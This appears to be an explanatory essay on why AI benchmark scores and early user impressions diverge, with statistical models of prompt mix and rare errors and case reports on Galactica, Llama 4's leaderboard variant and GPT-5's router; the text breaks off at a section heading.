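# Why benchmark scores and first user judgments of an AI model disagree

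## How a test score and a first impression are formed, and how they can disagree

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of writing through repeated rounds of what The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* calls a "fill-the-blank word-guessing game". People then use the model by sending it prompts, which are whatever they type or attach, such as a question, a request for a letter to a landlord, or a piece of computer code with a description of what is wrong with it.

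When a developer releases a new model, it publishes the model's scores on standard tests, and people outside the company try the model and share their opinions. The scores and opinions appear almost at once, and they can disagree sharply. In November 2022 Meta promoted Galactica as a model for science that could summarise papers and solve maths problems, then withdrew the public demo within three days after an outcry over its plausible falsehoods, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts. The problem persisted in November 2026, when Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported new benchmark highs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most of the feedback on it was negative.

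A benchmark score and a user's first impression measure different things, so they can disagree even when developers haven't gamed the test and users are judging sensibly.

### The score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The benchmark score is the share of items the model gets right by that metric. How well the score measures mathematical reasoning is a separate question, which psychologists call construct validity.

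Items come in different formats. A multiple-choice item lists several options and the model picks one. An open-ended task has no list: the model answers in its own words, or does a piece of work such as repairing a program. Bean and colleagues found plenty of both. Multiple choice supplied at least some of the items in 40.0 per cent of the benchmarks, and free responses did so in 46.4 per cent. Marking varied less. Some 81.3 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching, against 13.0 per cent that used human ratings, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. (Their corpus ends in 2024, so it does not cover the newest tests.)

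Benchmark designers also have to decide how many items of each kind to include. They often use whatever data is readily available. In the review, 12.3 per cent of benchmarks took all their items from such data, and another 27.0 per cent took some. This can matter in ways that are not obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on these questions would not predict its success with larger numbers. Organisations that combine several benchmarks into a single index make the same kind of choice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that they control the emphasis through the benchmarks they select and the weights they give to each category.

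An average also hides a lot about the model. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. They estimated how much better or worse each model did on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". When they removed this tendency from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

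The average also leaves out the effect of wording. A benchmark normally contains each question in one fixed wording, whereas users phrase the same request in many ways, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) shows why a single score cannot capture the difference. Suppose two models both score 80 per cent. Model C answers four-fifths of the questions correctly however they are worded, and never answers the rest correctly. Model D can answer every question correctly, but only under four-fifths of the wordings. If D's failures are independent, a user who tries three wordings and needs one correct answer will succeed 80 per cent of the time with C and 99.2 per cent of the time with D. A user who needs all three answers to be correct will succeed 80 per cent of the time with C and 51.2 per cent of the time with D.

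The version of a model that people use may also differ from the one that was tested. Training on text alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces a chat-tuned model. This later training changes which mistakes the model makes. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), base models may copy factual errors from their training text, and later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

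Testers and the public also tend to reach the model by different routes, called access surfaces. Testers mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and collect replies. Most of the public uses a chat window, where the company adds hidden instructions and may add web search, memory of earlier conversations and safety filters.

Leaderboards rank models by their scores. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses ideas from economics to describe what these rankings leave out. It treats the leaderboard as a consumer whose satisfaction depends only on a model's rank. Real users care about accuracy, price, speed and reliability on unfamiliar input, and each user trades these off differently. A model can therefore rank first and still be useless to someone who cannot afford to run it. The paper proposes publishing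 these figures separately so that users can re-rank the models with their own weights.

Some leaderboards use votes instead of an answer key. On Arena, a public website, a person types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one in a pairwise vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official ranking, and that the site turns them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. That model assigns each competitor i a positive strength r(i), and the probability that i beats j is r(i) / (r(i) + r(j)). A model with twice its rival's strength should therefore win two votes in three. An Arena rank is a hybrid of a test score and a first impression, since users write the prompts and judge the answers, but they vote without seeing the models' names, and each vote records only a preference between two answers.

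### The first impression

A first-contact judgment is the opinion of a model that people outside its developer, including invited preview testers, form in their first days or weeks of use. It usually rests on vibe-testing, an informal evaluation in which people try the model on their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Feelings to Metrics* that both the prompts and the criteria are personal. A programmer and a novelist will send the model different requests, and even if they sent the same one, they might disagree about which reply was good.

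Users can't try a model on every task, so they extrapolate from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise it. When they did, the revisions followed patterns that a fairly small language model could learn to predict. So an early success or failure changes what a user expects of the model on some tasks and not others, depending on which tasks the user sees as related.

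People also have expectations before they try a model. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser in the early trials, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that the adviser was inaccurate. In one experiment, they trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. Taking advice in an experiment differs from reviewing a new product, but if users of a new model start with similar confidence, they learn more from its errors than from its successes.

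Users then quickly share their impressions. On r/ChatGPT, a large forum on the discussion site Reddit, 27.2 per cent of all posts in the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025 carried at least one of three complaints linked to it, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). The answers shared on a forum are not a random sample, because people are more likely to post a confident but absurd answer than a serviceable meeting summary. Error salience is how strongly an error draws a judge's attention, which can differ from how much harm it does or how often it occurs.

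Reddit posts about AI systems are more often negative than positive, but sentiment varies considerably around releases. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and classified the sentiment of those that mentioned a single AI system. Of these, 38 per cent were negative and 20 per cent positive. Around Anthropic's releases, the positive share rose by 3.0 percentage points on average and the negative share fell by 4.4, whereas around the release of DeepSeek-R1 the positive share fell by 8.1 points and the negative share rose by 16.0. A constant level of negativity therefore cannot fully explain how posters react to releases. Reddit posters are not a cross-section of users, however, and these figures don't measure the opinions of the majority who don't post.

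### The same sum with different numbers in it

Both verdicts fit into one small piece of algebra. Sort everything a model might have to do into kinds of task, and call a kind k. Let p(k) be the share of test items of that kind and a(k) the model's success rate on them. The benchmark score is

S = Σ p(k) a(k),

where Σ means "add up over all kinds of task". The user's verdict can take a similar form:

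V = 1 − Σ q(k) w(k) [1 − u(k)].

Here q(k) is the share of the user's prompts that are of kind k, u(k) is the success rate as the user judges it, and w(k) is the weight the user puts on a failure. An ordinary failure has a weight of 1. If every failure is ordinary, V reduces to Σ q(k) u(k), which is the benchmark formula with the user's shares and success rates in place of the benchmark's. The shares q together form the user's prompt distribution, and any difference between p and q is a distribution shift.

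An example with invented numbers shows what a distribution shift can do. Models A and B are given exam questions, everyday writing tasks and trick questions. A trick question might be "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives as an example of a prompt that certain models may answer wrongly because little in their training text resembles it.

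| Kind of task | A succeeds | B succeeds | Share of the test | Share of the user's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 95% | 88% | 80% | 20% |
| Everyday writing | 70% | 85% | 15% | 60% |
| Trick questions | 60% | 80% | 5% | 20% |

On the test, A scores 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 89.5, and B scores 87.15 by the same formula, so A's developer can truthfully say that A is the better model on this test. Suppose the user agrees with the answer key about every reply and gives every failure a weight of 1, so that only the mix changes. A then scores 0.20 × 95 + 0.60 × 70 + 0.20 × 60 = 73, and B scores 84.6. The user prefers B by a wide margin, although neither model has changed and nobody has made a mistake.

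Both mixes contain three writing prompts for every trick. If that ratio stays fixed and only the share of exam questions changes, A leads as long as exam questions make up more than about 70 per cent of the total. They make up 80 per cent of the test, so a drop of about 10 percentage points is enough to reverse the ranking.

The example is built so that each model is strong where the other is weak. If A were at least as good as B at every kind of task, no fixed mix of tasks could put B ahead. Real models may be closer to that situation than the table suggests, and a new mix of prompts can lower every model's score without changing which one ranks first. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of failure-prone requests from real users, reports an average score of 45.9 per cent, against 84.1, 81.8 and 69.1 per cent on three established tests of open-ended answers, but the models stayed in broadly the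 same order, with several exceptions.

Vafa and colleagues described how the order can flip even when one model is better throughout. The formulas above treat q as a fact about the user, but q may depend on the model, because people choose what to ask partly based on what they believe the model can do. In their illustration, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly believes the first can do only arithmetic gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. The same user sees the second do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, it fails on a third of them.

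They also proved a general version. If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, then there is a way to choose questions for each model that makes the weaker one perform strictly better. The proof doesn't show that real people choose questions this way. The study's data suggest that some do: when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because brief experience with the models had made people overconfident.

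### A handful of prompts, a crowd of users

A person trying a new model does not know its success rate and can learn very little about it from five prompts. Suppose the model succeeds on 90 per cent of a user's prompts and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so about 41 per cent of users who try five prompts will see at least one failure.

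Comparisons between models are no more reliable. If the user in the table tries five prompts on A and five on B, all drawn independently from the user's own mix, on which B is far better (84.6 to 73), B will come out ahead only about 52 per cent of the time. The two will tie about 28 per cent of the time, and the user will conclude that A is better about 19 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement among early users must therefore be due to luck, however carefully they judge.

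Benchmarks have far more items, which helps with ordinary errors, but a test of 1,000 items still leaves A's score with a standard error of about one percentage point. A gap of 2.35 points between A and B is therefore less certain than it looks when published to two decimal places. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

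Tail errors are a different problem. These are serious failures so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. If one occurs once in 10,000 answers, the chance that it is absent from a test of 1,000 items is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 per cent. If 100,000 users then send the model five prompts each, they receive 500,000 answers, with an expected 50 such errors. A test can therefore find no tail errors while users report many of them online in the same week, even though the model fails at the same rate in both places.

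*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between changing the prompts and changing their number. A test may miss failures because its prompts differ from the public's. It may also miss them when it samples from exactly the right distribution, because evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while popular models receive billions a day. If prompt i has probability e(i) of producing the failure, the chance of at least one failure over n prompts is 1 − (1 − e(1))(1 − e(2))…(1 − e(n)), which rises towards 1 as n grows, even if every e(i) is tiny.

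A test needs many prompts to reliably catch a rare failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out the statistics for tests of harmful behaviour, and they apply to any rare failure. If a model fails once in a hundred prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5 per cent. If it fails once in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 prompts for the same assurance.

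Kaur's approach also shows how much a clean result should change our beliefs. Suppose we are unsure whether the model fails once in 10,000 answers or half as often. A run of 1,000 items with no failures lowers the odds of the worse rate by only about 5 per cent, while exactly one failure nearly doubles those odds. To that extent, people reason well when they pay more attention to one bad answer than to a spotless test.

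People who judge a model by one bad answer are reasoning well if they know how many answers it was picked from, but nobody knows that about a screenshot on social media. In 500,000 answers, a model ten times as reliable would still be expected to make about five such errors, and the chance of at least one would be above 99 per cent. So the existence of a shocking screenshot hardly helps to tell the two models apart.

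These calculations assume a constant error rate and independent prompts, but real prompts are not independent. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in the few prompts most likely to trigger a failure. Once somebody posts such a prompt, thousands of others can copy it. The forum then fills with reports of the same weakness, so the number of complaints is poor evidence of how often the model fails at anything else.

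### Five causes of the same clash

In the worked example, A lost its lead because the prompts changed. But a launch tends to change several things at once: the prompts, the answer format, the product, the weighting of errors and the expectations of the people judging. Any one of these could reverse the order of A and B, and for those other than the prompts, a small change could be enough. A bad reception alone cannot show which of them was responsible.

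One possible explanation is the format of the questions. If the exam questions are multiple-choice with four options, and a model guesses blindly whenever it does not know, then a model that knows a share K of the answers will score K + (1 − K)/4. A's 95 per cent then corresponds to knowing 93.3 per cent of the answers, and B's 88 per cent to knowing 84 per cent. Removing the lucky guesses makes A's lead on these questions larger, so guessing by itself cannot explain a reversal. For the format to explain it, the list of options would have to help A more than it helps B. A small difference would be enough. If A's success on exam questions fell by three points when it had to write out the answer, and B's did not fall, B would lead very slightly on the test's own mix of questions.

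The product could have the same effect. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chatbot interface, and accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*). A loss of that size would wipe out A's lead if it affected only A, but not if it affected both models equally. Some complaints about a product do not concern its answers. The r/ChatGPT posts after GPT-5's release included hundreds about lost or missing conversations and the removal of an older model, and test items could not measure either problem.

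Weighting can reverse the ranking even when the answers and the mix of questions stay the same. Trick questions make up only 5 per cent of the test, but users may count a failure on one more heavily than an ordinary failure, because it is embarrassing or makes a good screenshot. B overtakes A once a trick-question failure counts for more than about 3.4 ordinary ones. At a weight of 4, B leads by 84.15 to 83.5. Users may also disagree with the answer key about what counts as a failure. If they rejected one in thirty of A's correct exam answers as unreadable, and none of B's, A's lead would also disappear.

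Expectations differ in that they can reverse people's reactions without changing V. Suppose people report how far a model exceeded or fell short of what they expected. They expect A to succeed 95 per cent of the time after a much-praised launch, and B to succeed 85 per cent of the time after a quiet one. On the test's own mix, A succeeds 89.5 per cent of the time, which disappoints them by 5.5 points, while B's 87.15 per cent is 2.15 points better than they expected. If they had expected the same of both models, they would have preferred A.

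## Case reports: Galactica and Llama 4

Meta's language models Galactica and Llama 4 both had strong benchmark scores, and both met with public anger within days of release. People at the company have since given accounts of what went wrong, so these two launches are a good place to start looking for causes.

### The scores in the Galactica paper

Meta launched Galactica on 15 November 2022 with a paper, a set of downloadable models and a free public demo. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) presented the model as a successor to the search engine. It would write a literature review or encyclopedia article itself instead of listing documents for a scientist to read. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers, along with reference works, code, and chemical and protein data. The paper's abstract led with comparisons against other companies' models.

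| Test | The model's task | Galactica | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX equations | Write out a named equation in LaTeX, the notation scientists use to typeset formulas | 68.2% | 49.0% (OpenAI's GPT-3) |
| Mathematical MMLU | Pick the answer to a maths question from four options | 41.3% | 35.7% (DeepMind's Chinchilla) |
| MATH | Solve a competition problem and write down the answer | 20.4% | 8.8% (Google's PaLM 540B) |

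Two of these three tests are open-ended, so multiple-choice guessing cannot explain Galactica's lead. But the scores are low, and Galactica got four out of five MATH problems wrong. On MMLU, assuming both models guessed at random on questions they could not answer, Galactica could answer about 22 per cent of the questions and Chinchilla about 14 per cent. A benchmark table shows which model is ahead, but a scientist trying the demo wants to know whether its answer is right, regardless of how badly PaLM would have done on the same question.

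The paper also included test results that predicted the later trouble fairly well. Taylor and colleagues tested whether Galactica could name the correct paper to cite. The largest model did so for 51.9 per cent of 644 machine-learning concepts, 69.1 per cent of 110 concepts from other fields, and 36.6 per cent of 1,869 references taken from the text of real papers. They reported this as a success because the best search-based methods scored only 30.9, 17.3 and 8.2 per cent on the same three sets.

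However, a passage of scientific writing usually has several citations. If each has a 69.1 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a passage with five citations will have all five right about 16 per cent of the time. At 51.9 per cent, the figure is below 4 per cent. (A wrong citation can still be a real paper, so these tests don't measure how often Galactica invented one.)

Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica scored 26 per cent on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. This was higher than the scores of the two other models in the comparison, but they called it low in absolute terms. They also wrote that language models would need a way to verify their output before anyone used them in production.

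### Three days in public

Meta's publicity encouraged people to ask Galactica for whole documents. According to VentureBeat, Meta advertised that the model could "generate Wiki articles", among other things. Scientists asked for articles, often on subjects they knew well, and posted the results.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that every answer he got was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that some answers credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, judged 85 per cent of an encyclopedia entry about himself to be false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). The researchers writing in The Conversation asked about their own fields and received answers that used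 the right buzzwords but got details wrong, such as by confusing two related algorithms.

Some complaints had nothing to do with accuracy. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that the demo returned no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter.

Nobody counted how many of the demo's answers were sound, and people had an obvious reason to post the worst ones. But citation accuracy was somewhere between 37 and 69 per cent, so a user could find a bad reference without thousands of prompts or any ill will.

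Black worried mainly about the damage such errors would do. He expected false references to slip into real submissions and other papers to copy them. He considered an invented citation far worse than an ordinary wrong answer, partly because it would be hard to detect.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, responded on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

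### Was the public using Galactica for the wrong thing?

A year later Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, explained the launch in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). His team had eight people, far fewer than rival teams, and was overstretched. It released a demo of a base model without checks, assuming that four disclaimers about false output would be enough. The team wanted the demo partly to collect scientists' queries for later training. Taylor wrote that journalists instead "queried it outside its domain", but that the team should have known better.

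Since the team did not yet know its users' prompt distribution, it could hardly have weighted its tests to match.

In a later interview, Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said the team had raised the model's temperature to 0.7 for the demo. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and raising it improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. He therefore regarded the invented references as more of an implementation problem than a failure of the method. He also recalled that Galactica solved about 48 per cent of GSM8K's school maths problems in one attempt, but 98 per cent at least once in 100 attempts. He thought the model often had the knowledge to answer correctly but was unreliable. A visitor who judged the demo by a single answer would have seen mainly the unreliability.

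Critics did not accept that misuse was the problem. AI Weirdness, a blog about machine learning, gave Galactica some absurd prompts, and it generated a claim that 28 giraffes had flown on lunar missions. Galactica's defenders could fairly call these prompts leading questions, but the blog argued that anyone searching for something has to describe it, and that a research tool is of little use if it finds whatever is described, whether or not it exists.

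The blog's next tests were questions that a laser physics researcher might ask. Galactica gave the record output of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which was about a billion times too high by the blog's estimate. When asked for a reference on room-temperature fusion, which nobody has demonstrated, it cited a book that does not exist. These tests used a smaller version of Galactica after the demo had closed, so they are better evidence of the kind of error Galactica made than of how often the demo made errors.

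The critics' argument is stronger. Queries outside the domain can explain the giraffes, but suggesting references was one of Galactica's advertised purposes. Taylor's team had planned to build it into Overleaf, a website for writing scientific papers, where it would supply citations on request. Temperature may well have made the demo worse than the paper's own tests suggested, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model had already missed between 31 and 63 per cent of the citations in those tests.

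### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It also produced fluent but false statements, as OpenAI's announcement admitted. The public loved it anyway, and VentureBeat cites an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

In late 2022, a language model could therefore invent facts and still be well received. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, blamed Galactica's reception on too large a gap between expectations and reality. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project, but people had treated it as a product for writing their papers. She also said that it made things up less often than other models. Even if that is true, it may not have helped Galactica's reception, because a false reference matters more in a scientific paper than in a casual chat.

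Taylor gave much of the credit for ChatGPT's success to its chat window. Galactica was a base model and worked best when the prompt looked like the start of a document, while ChatGPT's users could just ask for what they wanted. Lambert recalled that Galactica would not write a poem about a sad goldfish on request, but wrote a good one if the user typed the request as a heading. Taylor nevertheless doubted that a better model, or further training on human feedback, would have saved Galactica. He thought Meta's reputation at the time, with the 2016 US election still in people's minds, made a hostile reception likely.

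The comparison cannot show which of these explanations is right, because ChatGPT differed from Galactica in training, interface, maker and intended audience. ChatGPT's number of users is also a poor measure of how accurate they thought it was, since someone can use a chatbot every week to draft emails without trusting its citations.

### Llama 4: two models with one name

Meta's next bad launch involved a score based on human preferences. On Saturday 5 April 2025, it released two Llama 4 models for anyone to download, Scout and the larger Maverick. In its launch post, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, the voting website now called Arena. This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the Maverick that people could download was a different model.

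Huang and Palazzolo report in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that the ranking made a good first impression. After developers started using the models, VentureBeat collected their complaints. In one user's test, Maverick scored 16 per cent on aider polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks, well below older models of similar size. Another user was "incredibly disappointed" after asking for a simulation of balls bouncing around a heptagon.

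Llama 4 also disappointed on long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Willison found in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the companies hosting it allowed only 128,000 or 328,000. The website Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a complicated story. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1 per cent and Scout 15.6 per cent (The Decoder, 2025).

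Llama 4 did well on some benchmarks. On a combined index of seven standard tests from the company Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 49, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which scored 53. Artificial Analysis then found that it had wrongly rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, Maverick rose from 49 to 50 and Scout from 36 to 43, so the original marking had made Scout look much worse than it was.

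Nathan Lambert, who had interviewed Taylor about Galactica, pointed out the switch in Interconnects' *Llama 4*. People had noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even when they followed Meta's recommended instructions. The reason was in the small print of Meta's post. Lambert called the advertised results fake, but he preferred the model Meta released, which he found "quite smart" and reasonable in tone, to the LMArena version, whose character he called "juvenile".

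### Meta's explanation and LMArena's response

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the mixed reports on the speed of the release. He wrote that Meta had published the models as soon as they were ready, and that the services hosting them would need several days to get their software working properly. He also denied an anonymous allegation that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

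In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to test the public version and changed its rules to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations". *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that Meta had not broken an explicit ban, since the old rules allowed customised models and the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental".

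LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Voters tend to reward length and formatting, and a statistical adjustment meant to remove those effects moved the model from second place to fifth. By 12 April, LMArena had ranked the public version separately, in 32nd place.

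Ranks can exaggerate differences, because many models have nearly the same score. The Decoder also points out that some older models ranked above Claude models that were in much wider use, so 32nd place did not mean that Maverick was the 32nd most useful model. The hosting bugs Al-Dahle blamed could well have made answers worse on some services that first weekend, but they do not account for the fall in rank, because the higher and lower ranks belonged to different models.

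In January 2026, as he was leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He had grievances, but Meta's own launch post supports him on this point. His remark is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the test questions.

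### Picking the best of many

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a wider problem with LMArena. Developers could test several unreleased models there under code names and publish only the score they liked best. The researchers counted 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images.

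Choosing the best score inflates it even when all the models are equally good. Suppose that N models have the same true score β. Each gets a finite number of votes, so its measured score is β plus some random error. Whenever N is at least 2,

E[max(measured scores)] > β,

where E means the average over many repetitions. The highest score probably belongs to a model that got lucky.

Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it does not answer the argument that developers can benefit from such noise by choosing when to publish.

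The size of the gain matters more. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of d points on LMArena's scale corresponds to a strength ratio of 10^(d/400), so a model with a 21-point lead would win about 53 votes in 100. LMArena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The 21-point and 11-point figures can both be right, because the error shrinks as votes accumulate.

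Singh and colleagues also gave much larger figures from a simulation, but these are hard to rely on. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten models in one passage and about 50 points for 20 models in another. LMArena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

The models in a real test are not identical, however, so a developer can also pick the one that voters genuinely prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena sees such selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other purposes, which Singh and colleagues doubted. They found that training a model on LMArena data raised its win rate on a related test,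 ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is little evidence of what real voters prefer.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues described it as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies, whereas LMArena said it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. LMArena had a reputation to protect, and eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

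Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private models at a time. LMArena agreed only to mark a published score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. New votes remove the luck from a score only if the developer releases the model it tested, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

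No one outside Meta and LMArena knows how much private selection contributed to the score of 1417. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private models but could not see their scores. A lucky gain of 10 or 20 points is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places, so the customised style is the more likely reason.

### How far the two cases separate the causes

Galactica's launch combined nearly all the possible causes of disagreement. The tests required one equation or one citation, while the public requested whole articles. The demo used a higher temperature and a crude filter. Scientists cared a lot about false references, and Meta had raised their expectations. Nobody varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The case does show that a model can beat its rivals on a test and still be too unreliable for the job. The developers had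 already measured part of the problem, and anyone who read their citation results as error rates could have predicted many of the complaints.

The Llama 4 case is closer to a controlled comparison. LMArena tested both versions of Maverick on the same website, with the same voting system, within a few weeks of each other. The experimental version ranked second and the public version ranked 32nd. Little else had changed, so most of the difference must come from the models themselves.

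Human voting offers no protection if voters see a different model from the one users get. The score of 1417 and the public's complaints were about different models, so their disagreement is poor evidence that voters and users want different things. When LMArena tested the public version, its low rank fitted the public's disappointment fairly well. That agreement may be partly a coincidence, though, because voters compared short chats, while many of the loudest complaints were about code and very long documents.

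## Case reports: GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Voters ranked a different Llama 4 model from the one the public downloaded. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 four months later had a subtler version of this problem. The public could use the models OpenAI had tested, but software chose between them, and users often couldn't tell which one had answered.

### GPT-5 and its first reviews

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. In its announcement, the company reported scores of 94.6 per cent on the AIME 2025 maths exam and 84.2 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. On SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent. Voters on LMArena also ranked it first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert.

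People with early access to GPT-5 mostly liked it. After two weeks of use, the programmer Simon Willison did not find it a dramatic leap, but he wrote that it rarely made mistakes and was his new favourite model. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, was impressed by how much it did without detailed instructions.

The public was much less happy. More than a quarter of the posts on r/ChatGPT that week contained a complaint linked to the release. People were angry about several things, and the details of the launch help to separate them.

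### The router and its fault

Until then, ChatGPT users had picked a model from a menu. Subscribers could send easy questions to GPT-4o, which replied at once, and hard ones to o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI replaced the menu with a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, both called GPT-5. Subscribers could still select the reasoning model manually, but only for a limited number of messages a week. The router did not affect programmers who used the API, because they chose the model and the amount of reasoning themselves.

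OpenAI's headline scores came from the reasoning model. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent with reasoning and 52.8 per cent without it, while the older o3 scored 69.1 per cent. Suppose that a programmer used to give every task to o3, and that the router now sends a share r of those tasks to GPT-5's reasoning model, choosing at random. The programmer's success rate is then

52.8 + 22.1r,

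which is above 69.1 only if r is more than about 0.74. A random router would therefore have to pick the reasoning model about three times in four just to match o3. A good router could manage with fewer, because it would pick out the tasks that the fast model was going to fail.

The router broke on launch day, when many people first tried GPT-5. Altman wrote on X the next day that it had been down for much of the day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. If every request went to the fast model during those hours, the programmer's success rate would have dropped from 69.1 to 52.8 per cent.

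OpenAI fixed the fault within a day, but the complaints continued. Mollick pointed out that even a working router could give people one of the best models available or one of the worst, and could switch between them mid-conversation. Altman later reported that daily use of reasoning models had risen from 7 to 24 per cent of subscribers and from under 1 to 7 per cent of free users. The router therefore introduced many people to reasoning models, but on a typical day more than 90 per cent of free users still used only the fast model.

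### Simple errors, a colder tone and the loss of GPT-4o

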